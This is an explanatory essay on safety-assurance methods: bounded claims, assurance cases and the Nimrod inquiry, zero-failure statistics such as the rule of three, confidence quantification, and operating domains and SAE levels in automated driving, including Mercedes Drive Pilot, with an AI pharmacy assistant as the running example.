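An *envelope-constrained* claim is that the system is safe within a validated range of operation, and also that it will stop, do less or hand over to a human if it detects that it has left that range. For the pharmacy, the claim might be that the assistant recognises questions about children and refers them to a specialist.

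An assistant that detects queries outside the claim's limits, such as those about children, could do more against overgeneralised trust than careful wording, since it protects a pharmacist who has never read the claim. If a pharmacy sends 10 queries a day about children and 1 in 50 answers contains a harmful error, there will be one such error every five days on average. If the assistant detects 95% of these queries, the figure falls to one every 100 days. This argument needs evidence that the detection rate really is 95%, including for queries that don't mention the patient's age.

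Lee and colleagues found that conditional claims backed by test results were the most common form. Yet their classification lists 33 studies that explicitly assert safety without specific constraints and 26 that state constrained claims. Twenty studies appear on both lists, perhaps because many authors put a broad claim at the top and narrower ones underneath. The review also found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. At most 10% of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

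*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US defence proposal, puts the limit into the top claim of every assurance case. It suggests a standard claim for all military AI, which is that a system used "within its defined scope" will, at every stage of its life, do its intended job and create no unacceptable risks. The authors work at the Department of Defense, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, but the department has not necessarily adopted the proposal.

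The standard claim requires a developer to define a scope, which is an improvement on "the system is safe". But the same wording would fit a translation tool or an armed drone, so the limits are all in a separate document. The claim for a drone is bounded if that document specifies daylight, a maximum wind speed and a type of terrain, but it has almost no limits if the document specifies "military operations". The framework also calls a system "assured" when the relevant people have accepted its top claim. A commander who hears only that a drone is "assured" has received a system rating with a single grade, without the scope.

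### "Acceptably safe"

An assurance case with dozens of boxes can still have a very broad top claim. Kelly (2011), in lecture slides, describes the purpose of a safety case as arguing that a system will be "acceptably safe in a given context". SCSC's worked example has a similar top goal, that a factory press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. Context boxes identify the press, its operation and the plant, but none defines "acceptably safe". SCSC consider this legitimate because the argument underneath is meant to establish what "safe" means.

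That works for an engineer who reads the whole diagram. Someone who reads only the top goal learns where the press is, but not which injuries the author considered or how likely an injury can be before the press becomes unacceptable. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard does not prevent this either, because it leaves the choice of top claim open and sets no requirements for the quality of an assurance case's contents. A developer could therefore follow the notation perfectly and still finish with a verdict on the whole system as vague as "Level 3 of 4".

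Feakins and colleagues found an even broader claim in a published template for frontier AI, a CAE argument about whether a model could help with hacking. The claim is that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They object that the template supports this directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. The wording is also a problem, because no set of tests could establish that there is *no* risk from any attacker with any tools. This matters in practice because companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks.

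A broad claim at the top is still useful because somebody has to decide whether to release the whole system, and a collection of narrow claims may leave gaps between them. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this could happen with a military robot. Security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an enemy could use a specially printed patch to fool the robot's vision and cause a dangerous movement, so both findings can be correct within their scope while the robot is unsafe.

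An author who sets a broad top goal has to explain why the smaller goals together cover everything that matters. A broad goal is useful for finding gaps but much less useful for telling a pharmacist what she can rely on. The claims one or two levels down would usually help her more, if someone extracts them from the diagram with their context.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that the author knows the conclusion in advance. A developer who wants to release a product starts with the claim that it is acceptably safe and looks for reasons to believe it. The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft.

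On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and the crew could not reach. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to lead an inquiry, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod aircraft had a recent safety case. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's findings that the safety case took nearly four years to produce, up to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. According to the inquiry, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

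*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the Nimrod safety case went wrong. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. 40% of the risks had not been properly resolved or reduced, including the one that destroyed the Nimrod XV230, and the case did not address the missing fire suppression system even though fuel and hot pipes were close together.

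Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. Military safety cases tended to argue that a system was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so became self-fulfilling. He warned that GSN could encourage this, because the top goal is the answer the author hopes to reach. He had seen GSN diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. He also passed on a warning from Kelly, GSN's main developer, about goals such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that just refer readers to a hazard log, which may not fully support the claim.

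Bounded claims might have helped save the Nimrod. An author who had to write "a fuel leak in this bay cannot start a fire, because..." would have had trouble giving a reason. Haddon-Cave endorsed related advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that the system is safe, and identifying the areas that still needed work. They noted that systems normally enter service with limitations. But authors who already believed that the Nimrod was safe could have written many narrow, true claims about other parts of the aircraft and left out this bay.

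Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in her testimony on offshore drilling, the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In such a culture, employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. She says the Nimrod inquiry found that safety cases were a major contributor to the accident. She has also argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly notice evidence that it is, and that engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

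Haddon-Cave's own conclusion was milder. He said safety cases had become part of the problem in some fields, but he called them "invaluable" when used properly and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with help from the equipment's operators, and renamed "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

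The Nimrod crash followed a serious failure of a safety case. We can't estimate how often safety cases fail from crash inquiries alone, because they leave out the successes, such as a safety case that leads engineers to fix a leaking pipe before it causes a crash.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

One response to this objection is to include doubts in the argument. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. It resembles Toulmin's rebuttal, which none of the six main elements of GSN represents. SCSC added a notation for it in the 2021 edition of the standard. A dashed arrow now connects a challenge to the element or arrow it disputes, and a cross marks anything the challenge defeats. The challenge needs its own evidence, and the author can challenge it in return.

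Several defeaters could apply to the pharmacy argument:

- The two pharmacists who marked the answers saw each other's marks, so the second may have missed the same errors as the first.
- The log leaves out queries that pharmacists abandoned halfway, and these may have been the hardest ones.
- In January the hospital began to stock a blood thinner that does not appear anywhere in last year's log.

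SCSC warn authors to direct a challenge at the part of the argument it calls into question. The new blood thinner casts doubt on A1, the assumption that next month's queries will be similar to last year's. It gives no reason to doubt Sn1, which accurately records last year's queries.

The assessor can deal with the blood thinner either by collecting more evidence, testing several thousand queries about it, or by adding "except for drugs introduced since January" to C1. Adding the exception takes almost no effort and leaves an accurate, slightly narrower claim. Searching for defeaters therefore also helps the assessor discover which limits a claim needs. But if the assessor always adds an exception instead of testing, the claim may end up with more exceptions than any pharmacist can remember.

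Robin Bloomfield, who had earlier helped to develop CAE at Adelard, and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020. This method makes defeaters central to a CAE argument. Authors look for defeaters throughout the project and record each one with its answer. They should accept the top claim only when no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision. The method also restricts arguments to a few standard steps, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one, so a reviewer knows what to ask at each step, for example whether the parts cover the whole claim.

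Recording defeaters addresses Leveson's complaint more directly than ordinary CAE does, because a case with none looks unfinished. But the author still has a stake in the result. A developer can fill a case with weak objections and answer them all, and a defeater such as the blood thinner will be listed only if somebody thinks of it.

Independent challenge is supposed to help with that. SCSC recommends critically evaluating a case during writing, at approval and while it remains in use. Haddon-Cave reports that Kelly thought a safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at attacking its assumptions, and that the attacker was too often missing.

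The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. *The Nimrod Review*, as extracted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure. Hiring an outside adviser evidently isn't enough if the adviser doesn't examine the hazards closely. After the inquiry, the government created the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment organisation, describes as an independent regulator.

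Haddon-Cave also drew on evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A senior railway inspector testified that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". Another witness said auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Some senior executives had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This suggests that the best challengers may be the people who use a system every day, such as the pharmacists who know which questions the assistant gets wrong.

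There is little evidence that any of these remedies works, and it is mostly testimony after accidents and the judgement of people who write assurance cases for a living. A better test would be to plant known faults in a set of systems, have some teams write ordinary assurance cases and others search for defeaters, and count how many faults each group found. Without results from such tests, a long list of answered defeaters shows that the writers looked for problems, but gives little idea of how many they missed.

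## Measuring the support for a claim

An assessor can calculate how much doubt a set of test results leaves, although nobody can count the objections that a team failed to think of. The pharmacy argument relied on such a calculation in J1, its justification for treating 3,000 queries without a harmful error as support for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the assistant's true rate of harmful errors. The chance that it answers one query without a harmful error is 1 − p, and the chance that it does so for *n* randomly chosen queries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

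> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

> p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean queries, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 5%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and it also works for subgroups such as age groups.

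Subgroups get much weaker limits. If 150 of the 3,000 test queries were about patients over 80, the clean record supports a limit of only 1 in 50 for those patients. If three queries were about a rarely prescribed drug, the limit for that drug is 63%. (Eypasch and colleagues' version of the rule needs more than 30 cases, so this last figure comes from the exact formula.)

The rule also no longer applies after a single failure, a shortcoming that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. One harmful error in 3,000 queries raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and the assessor would need about 4,740 queries in total, with no further errors, to return to 1 in 1,000. Testing a fresh sample and reporting only the clean run would be cheating. An assistant that makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of passing each 3,000-query test, so after 14 attempts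 it has probably passed at least once.

A test that allows no errors needs relatively few queries, but it rejects many good systems. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would fail the 3,000-query test 78% of the time. A fairer test uses more queries and allows a few errors. We can calculate, using a formula in Wiesbrock (2026), *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, that a test needs about 20,000 queries to give this assistant an 80% chance of passing while giving an assistant exactly at the limit only a 5% chance.

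### 275 million miles

For rare harms, the rule of three can require an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

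Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, with no deaths. By the rule of three, that gives an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. The cars may have been much safer than people, but 1.3 million miles was too few to tell.

Setting an upper limit on the rate of a more common harm takes fewer miles. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher. Estimating a death rate as low as the human one to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

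Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence. Software updates make the problem worse, because no developer would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years of testing.

### Confidence and belief

"95% confidence" describes how well the test procedure catches bad assistants, not the chance that the claim is true. Kalra and Paddock explain that once the results are in, the true rate either is or isn't within the calculated limit. The chance that a particular assistant is good also depends on how many bad ones there were to begin with.

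Suppose developers submit 1,000 pharmacy assistants for testing against a limit of 1 harmful error in 1,000 queries. Ten of the assistants are good, with a harmful error in 1 of 10,000 queries, and the other 990 are bad, with one in 750. About 7 of the good assistants will answer 3,000 test queries without a harmful error, and so will about 18 of the bad ones. The developers of all 25 can truthfully advertise that their assistants meet the limit "with 95% confidence", but only 7 of the assistants actually meet it. If 900 of the 1,000 assistants had been good, more than 99% of those that passed would meet it.

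A *degree of belief* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim based on everything they know. To calculate it from test results, an assessor needs a *prior*, which is an opinion held before the test about which error rates are likely. Some priors are meant to be neutral, but according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, they can give conflicting answers when there have been no failures. For example, after 3,000 clean queries, the pharmacy claim is 95% likely to be true if the prior treats all error rates as equally likely, but 98.6% likely under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. The article recommends using real knowledge instead, which for the pharmacy might be the record of similar assistants.

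### How doubt adds to risk

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how doubt about a claim affects the risk of relying on it. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Suppose an assessor believes that a system's probability of failure is at most *y*, but has a doubt of *x* that this is true. She isn't willing to say anything more precise. To find the worst case that fits her opinion, assume that if the claim is true, the system fails with probability y, the highest value the claim allows. If the claim is false, assume that the system fails every time. Then:

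> Chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the pharmacy, let the doubt be x = 0.05 and the claimed limit y = 0.001. The result is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095, or about 1 in 20, and almost all of it comes from the doubt.

If an assistant has answered 3,000 queries without a harmful error, an assessor who started by treating all error rates as equally likely would put the chance of a harmful error on the next query at about 1 in 3,000. But that calculation assumes that the test was sound. If the log left out the hardest queries, for example, the clean record could be very weak evidence that the assistant is reliable, and running more queries in the same way wouldn't help.

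The x in the formula should therefore cover all of the assessor's doubts, so she can't just copy the 5% from the statistical test. In a follow-up, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge.

A less extreme assumption would make the chance of failure much lower. If the assessor were sure the true error rate was no more than 100 times the limit, the chance would fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 170. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for such assumptions but consider them harder to defend.

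The formula also shows how much confidence an ambitious claim needs. The assessor could support an overall failure probability of 1 in 1,000 by arguing for a limit of 1 in 10,000, but she would have to be 99.91% sure of that limit. For an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, she would have to be more than 99.999% sure of an even stricter limit. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

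Doubt can also affect how to interpret a safety integrity level (SIL). Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of 0.01, on the border with SIL 1. The small chance that the function was much worse than SIL 2 raised the average. This supports safety assessors' habit of sometimes treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but leaves considerable doubt.

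### When people use a system outside the claim

Similar arithmetic applies to queries outside a claim's scope. Suppose the pharmacy claim is certainly true, but 10% of the queries are about children, injections or other matters that nobody has tested. The only guaranteed limit on errors in those queries is 100%. For all queries together, the limit is:

> 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

In a pharmacy that sends 200 queries a day, 180 are within the claim's scope and should produce at most one harmful error every five or six days, on average. The evidence doesn't rule out a harmful error on every one of the other 20, so the guaranteed limit on the rate of harmful errors rises from 0.1% for queries within the scope to about 10% for all queries.

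The assistant probably won't get all 20 wrong, so 10% isn't a forecast. It is still useful for deciding what to do next:

| Situation | Guaranteed limit on harmful errors |
|---|---|
| All queries are within scope | 0.10% |
| 10% are outside, and nothing is known about them | 10.09% |
| The same, but the limit within scope is 1 in 10,000 | 10.01% |
| Only 5% are outside, and nothing is known about them | 5.10% |
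| 10% are outside, with a limit of 1 in 50 for those queries | 0.29% |

To tighten the limit within scope to 1 in 10,000, the assessor would have to run another 27,000 queries without a harmful error, and the overall limit would barely change. Halving the use outside the scope would almost halve it. But the best investment would be to test 150 randomly chosen queries from outside the scope. If all the answers were free of harmful errors, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 50 for those queries and reduce the overall limit to 0.29%. (Adding separate limits like this compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes, so the real risk is probably lower.)

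If the assistant is as bad at these queries as it was at children's doses in the earlier example, the pharmacy would probably find about three harmful errors in the 150 queries. It would then know to stop using the assistant for queries of this kind.

### What makes trials representative

The rule of three works only if the test queries are a random sample of the queries that people will send. Wiesbrock, who works on tests for automated trains, illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 photos of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, one competent tester would approve the classifier and another would reject it.

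Software testers often choose a small set of cases that covers as many combinations of features as possible. This is a good way to find bugs, but it can't give a reliable error rate, because a combination that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs every hour.

Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistic model of the system's *operational design domain* (operating domain for short), the conditions the system is designed to work in. Engineers first list everything that can occur in the domain, such as signals, curves and weather, and divide each property into classes, such as "strong wind" and "weak wind". This sorts all possible situations into groups, and the engineers then need a probability for each group.

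There are far too many combinations for anyone to enter these probabilities by hand. Instead, the engineers specify how common each property is on its own and add rules for how properties depend on each other, for example that summers are warmer than winters. An algorithm works out the probabilities of the combinations, and a computer can then draw random test cases from the model.

A pharmacy with a good log can sample from it. A model would be more useful to a hospital that has no log yet, or one whose patients are much older than those in the original test. The hospital's assessor could keep the old results and give more weight to the answers about older patients. Wiesbrock points out that this reweighting changes the statistical confidence, so the assessor must recalculate it.

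Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the groups until the system was equally likely to fail anywhere within a group. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice. Engineers would need to know a lot about where the system fails before they could know where to divide. But he reports experiments in which even rough models gave much better results than tests that ignored how common each situation was.

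Even with a representative sample, a good average can hide a dangerous failure, as it did with the children's doses. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are the same size, the train meets the requirement on average but not for people with dark skin. Setting a separate limit for each group would fix this. By the rule of three, showing that the train meets each limit would take 300 million trials per group without a miss.

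Random sampling also doesn't measure how well a system withstands attack. An attacker chooses the queries most likely to make the system fail, so a low error rate on ordinary queries can't support a claim about security.

### Scores for whole arguments

Some parts of the pharmacy argument can't be tested by running 3,000 trials, such as the assumption that next month's queries will resemble last year's. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to combine experts' confidence in each part of an assurance case into a single score for the top claim.

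Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. The other three had no worked example that would allow a fair test.

One method gave a score of 0.80 to an argument that engineers had dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence about one hazard from strong to very weak, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. An engineer could therefore hide a serious problem by splitting the other hazards into smaller ones.

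In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A questionnaire could give a very high score to a list written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, provided that they worked independently and someone had recorded their attendance at relevant workshops.

Most of the methods had no rule for the context elements of GSN, which hold the limits of a claim. One method did, but it treated the fit between the evidence and the context as only one of several factors. Graydon and Holloway showed that this method might recommend accepting a claim even if all the evidence came from an entirely different system. For the pharmacy, this would be like using a trial on adults to support a claim about newborns.

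Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, respond that most of these failures come from calculating confidence in arguments without first checking their logic. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers look for defeaters and check that every step is sound before they calculate anything. They would reject the argument with very weak evidence about one hazard without scoring it.

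Bloomfield and Rushby also changed their own method. They used to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims, or add up the doubts. With 20 supporting claims at 95% each, multiplication gives 36% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts leaves zero confidence. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In the new method, the calculation depends on how the claims fit together. For example, confidence can rise when two kinds of evidence address the same concern in different ways.

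This answers the most extreme counterexamples well, but it relies mostly on reviewers to judge whether each step is sound. Graydon and Holloway suggested testing any scoring method more directly, by checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different reasonable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Until a method passes such tests, its score is better used to find weak parts of an argument than to decide whether to release a system.

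### Numbers and words

Graydon and Holloway worry that a precise-looking number will make people trust an argument more than they should. An assessor could avoid this by using a verbal grade, such as "high confidence", but people may interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

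People are also inconsistent in how they use verbal scales. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students graded arguments on a five-point verbal scale. When students graded the same argument a second time, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a grade. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby report that few practitioners in surveys and interviews showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods, and that some doubt a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number".

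Where a number comes from matters more than whether there is one. Another assessor could check the 95% in the pharmacy claim by counting errors in a new sample. If the same assessor were "90% sure" that next month's queries will resemble last year's, that would be an opinion. Calling it "high confidence" would make it vaguer without making it any better supported. An assessor could instead give numbers for what people have counted and describe the rest in words:

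> The assistant made no harmful errors in 3,000 random queries about adult oral doses, which gives 95% confidence that its harmful error rate on such queries is at most 1 in 1,000. We assume that future queries will be similar. About 10% of this pharmacy's queries are about other matters, which we have not tested.

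## Driving automation levels and operating domains

Engineers who work on automated driving use a system's operating domain, the conditions they designed it for, to mark where people can rely on it. They also use a much better known scale of six levels, which describes how driving is divided between the person and the system.

### How the levels divide the driving

The scale is SAE J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in 2014. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching for objects and events and responding to them. There is also the *fallback*, the job of taking over when the system fails or is about to leave its operating domain. Each level is a different way to share these jobs between a person and a car:

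| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who does the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| **1** | Car does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| **2** | Car | Person | Person | Limited |
| **3** | Car | Car | Person, when the car asks | Limited |
| **4** | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
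| **5** | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the driver has to supervise the car all the time. At Level 3, she may look away, but she must be ready to drive again when the car alerts her. At Level 4, she can sleep, because the car has to stop safely by itself if nobody takes over.

A driving automation level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and the driver's job changes when she switches between them. Calling it "a Level 3 car" is therefore the same kind of mistake as calling a plant "SIL 2", since a SIL applies to a safety function within the plant.

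SAE International states that the levels imply no order of merit or technical sophistication, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The levels also don't measure how well a system performs. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to how they intend people to use the feature. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and that person is still officially its "fallback-ready user". SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level.

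An SAE level describes which driving tasks the manufacturer has assigned to the car and which to the person using it. It therefore does not measure how safe a feature is or how strong the evidence for its safety is, and it does not guarantee that the car or the person will do those tasks well.

An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both the level and the operating domain. SAE International calls this combination a *usage specification*, such as "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centers". A higher level does not always mean a harder engineering problem. Airport shuttles that run without drivers on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but according to SAE International, a Level 3 system for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer.

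### What an operating domain contains

SAE International defines a driving automation system's operating domain as the conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function." These include geography, weather, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Two other standards give developers a common list of conditions to describe.

The British one, PAS 1883, came first. Its technical author was Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. He sorts the conditions into three groups:

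| Group | Main attributes |
|---|---|
| **Scenery** | Zones such as school areas; road type, shape, lanes, signs, edges and surface; junctions; bridges, tunnels and crossings; buildings and street lights; roadworks |
| **Environmental conditions** | Wind, rain and snow; fog, dust and smoke; daylight and artificial light; radio links and satellite positioning |
| **Dynamic elements** | Amount and type of traffic, including pedestrians and animals; the car's own speed |

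Many of these attributes have numerical thresholds. Light rain is less than 2.5 mm an hour, moderate rain is up to 7.6 mm and heavy rain is up to 50 mm. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux. Developers may choose different bands for rain, but they have to give its intensity in millimetres per hour and the period and area over which they measured it.

In Khastgir's sample checklist, a system can use motorways and larger roads but not minor ones. It needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and traffic that drives on the left. It can't use bus lanes or drive on cobblestones. Khastgir notes that a checklist may miss how conditions depend on each other. For example, if a system could use motorways only when it isn't raining, a developer would have to write this out as a sentence.

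The list became the basis of an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard. ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), has a valuable rule that a developer who names a broad condition also includes everything under it. If the domain simply includes "rain", the system has to cope with a cloudburst, so a developer whose system can handle only light rain must write "less than 2.5 mm an hour". In the safety cases for the factory press and the military robot, a vague top claim left the reader guessing, but under this rule a vague condition commits the developer to more than it may have intended.

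ISO also distinguishes the operating domain from the *target operational domain*, the conditions in the place where someone plans to use the system. A city might have trams, snow and steep hills, while the system's domain includes only trams and hills. Comparing the two lists before the cars arrive shows that snow is not covered, so someone has to decide what will happen when it snows.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

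In June 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for private cars. The conditions in the announcement by the state's motor vehicle department, California DMV (2023), are short enough to write as one sentence:

Drive Pilot may drive on designated California highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, but not in construction zones or in heavy rain, heavy fog, floods or other weather that affects its performance.

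An owner learns much more from this than from "Level 3", including that she can't watch a film on a city street or on the way home after dark. But the announcement has no threshold for "heavy" rain, and nobody can apply the last exclusion without knowing which weather affects the system. The sentence has the scope of a bounded claim, but it only permits use and includes no performance figure like the pharmacy's 1 error in 1,000 queries.

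The German approval has different limits. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reports that the first version was limited to 60 km/h. According to TÜV Rheinland, which carried out approval tests, people could use it only in traffic jams and heavy traffic. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced in December that the authorities had approved an update for flowing traffic at up to 95 km/h on all 13,191 km of the autobahn network "under certain conditions". According to aeemobility's *Mercedes-Benz*, these include staying in the right-hand lane and following another vehicle.

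The update required no changes to the car's parts, but Carscoops reported that the limit in the United States remained 60 km/h until regulators approved a higher one. A domain limit may therefore reflect one country's law rather than what the engineers think the system can do.

When a condition fails, the system hands the driving back in several steps:

1. The system continually compares the conditions around the car with those in its domain. It may cope with a short gap in the lane markings, but a long one counts as leaving the domain.
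2. As the car approaches a limit, the system asks the person to take over and leaves her time to do so.
3. If she doesn't respond, the prompts become more urgent.
4. If she still hasn't responded when the time runs out, the system brakes to a controlled stop and turns on the hazard lights.

The controlled stop does not make Drive Pilot a Level 4 system. Under the SAE definitions, a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over, and may stop in its lane if she fails to. That person must also notice some faults without a prompt, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

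Drive Pilot's operating domain kept changing after the cars were sold. California's 2023 permit excluded construction zones, but in June 2025 Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) told dealers about a software update that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones. An owner who remembered the limits from the compulsory training video could have been wrong about them two years later.

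Mercedes-Benz has since stopped offering Drive Pilot on new versions of its flagship car. The system reached American customers in late 2023. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described it as "temporarily scrapped". EVMagz reported that the updated S-Class would not have it and that the electric EQS would probably lose it later in the year. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, supplier changes and the system's limited usefulness in such narrow conditions. According to WardsAuto, the company is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

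American buyers will instead get a system that Mercedes-Benz calls "Level 2++". *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven, November 2026) describes a demonstration on the streets of San Francisco, where Drive Pilot was never allowed to operate. Selected Californian owners can use the new system from December 2026, and the rest of the country is due to get it in spring 2027. It works in many more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

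This result is awkward for supporters of bounded claims. Drive Pilot had clear limits, and its maker accepted responsibility for watching the road within them, but the domain was apparently too small to justify the cost. The company can sell a system with a much larger domain if the driver watches the road. SAE International rules out fractional and qualified levels, such as "Level 2++", because they make it unclear who is responsible for what. A buyer could easily think the plus signs mean she can pay less attention.

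### The dispute over the levels

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the SAE levels for years. He points out that J3016 is not a safety standard, so a company can follow it fully and still build a dangerous car. He also objects that the levels describe the equipment from an engineer's point of view, while drivers and lawmakers mainly need to know what the person in the car has to do.

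J3016 gives Koopman some support. SAE International acknowledges that monitoring the driver can help prevent misuse at Levels 2 and 3, but the standard imposes no requirements, so a feature can be classified as Level 2 without driver monitoring. Because the level depends on what the manufacturer intends, evidence that drivers routinely stop watching the road would not change that classification.

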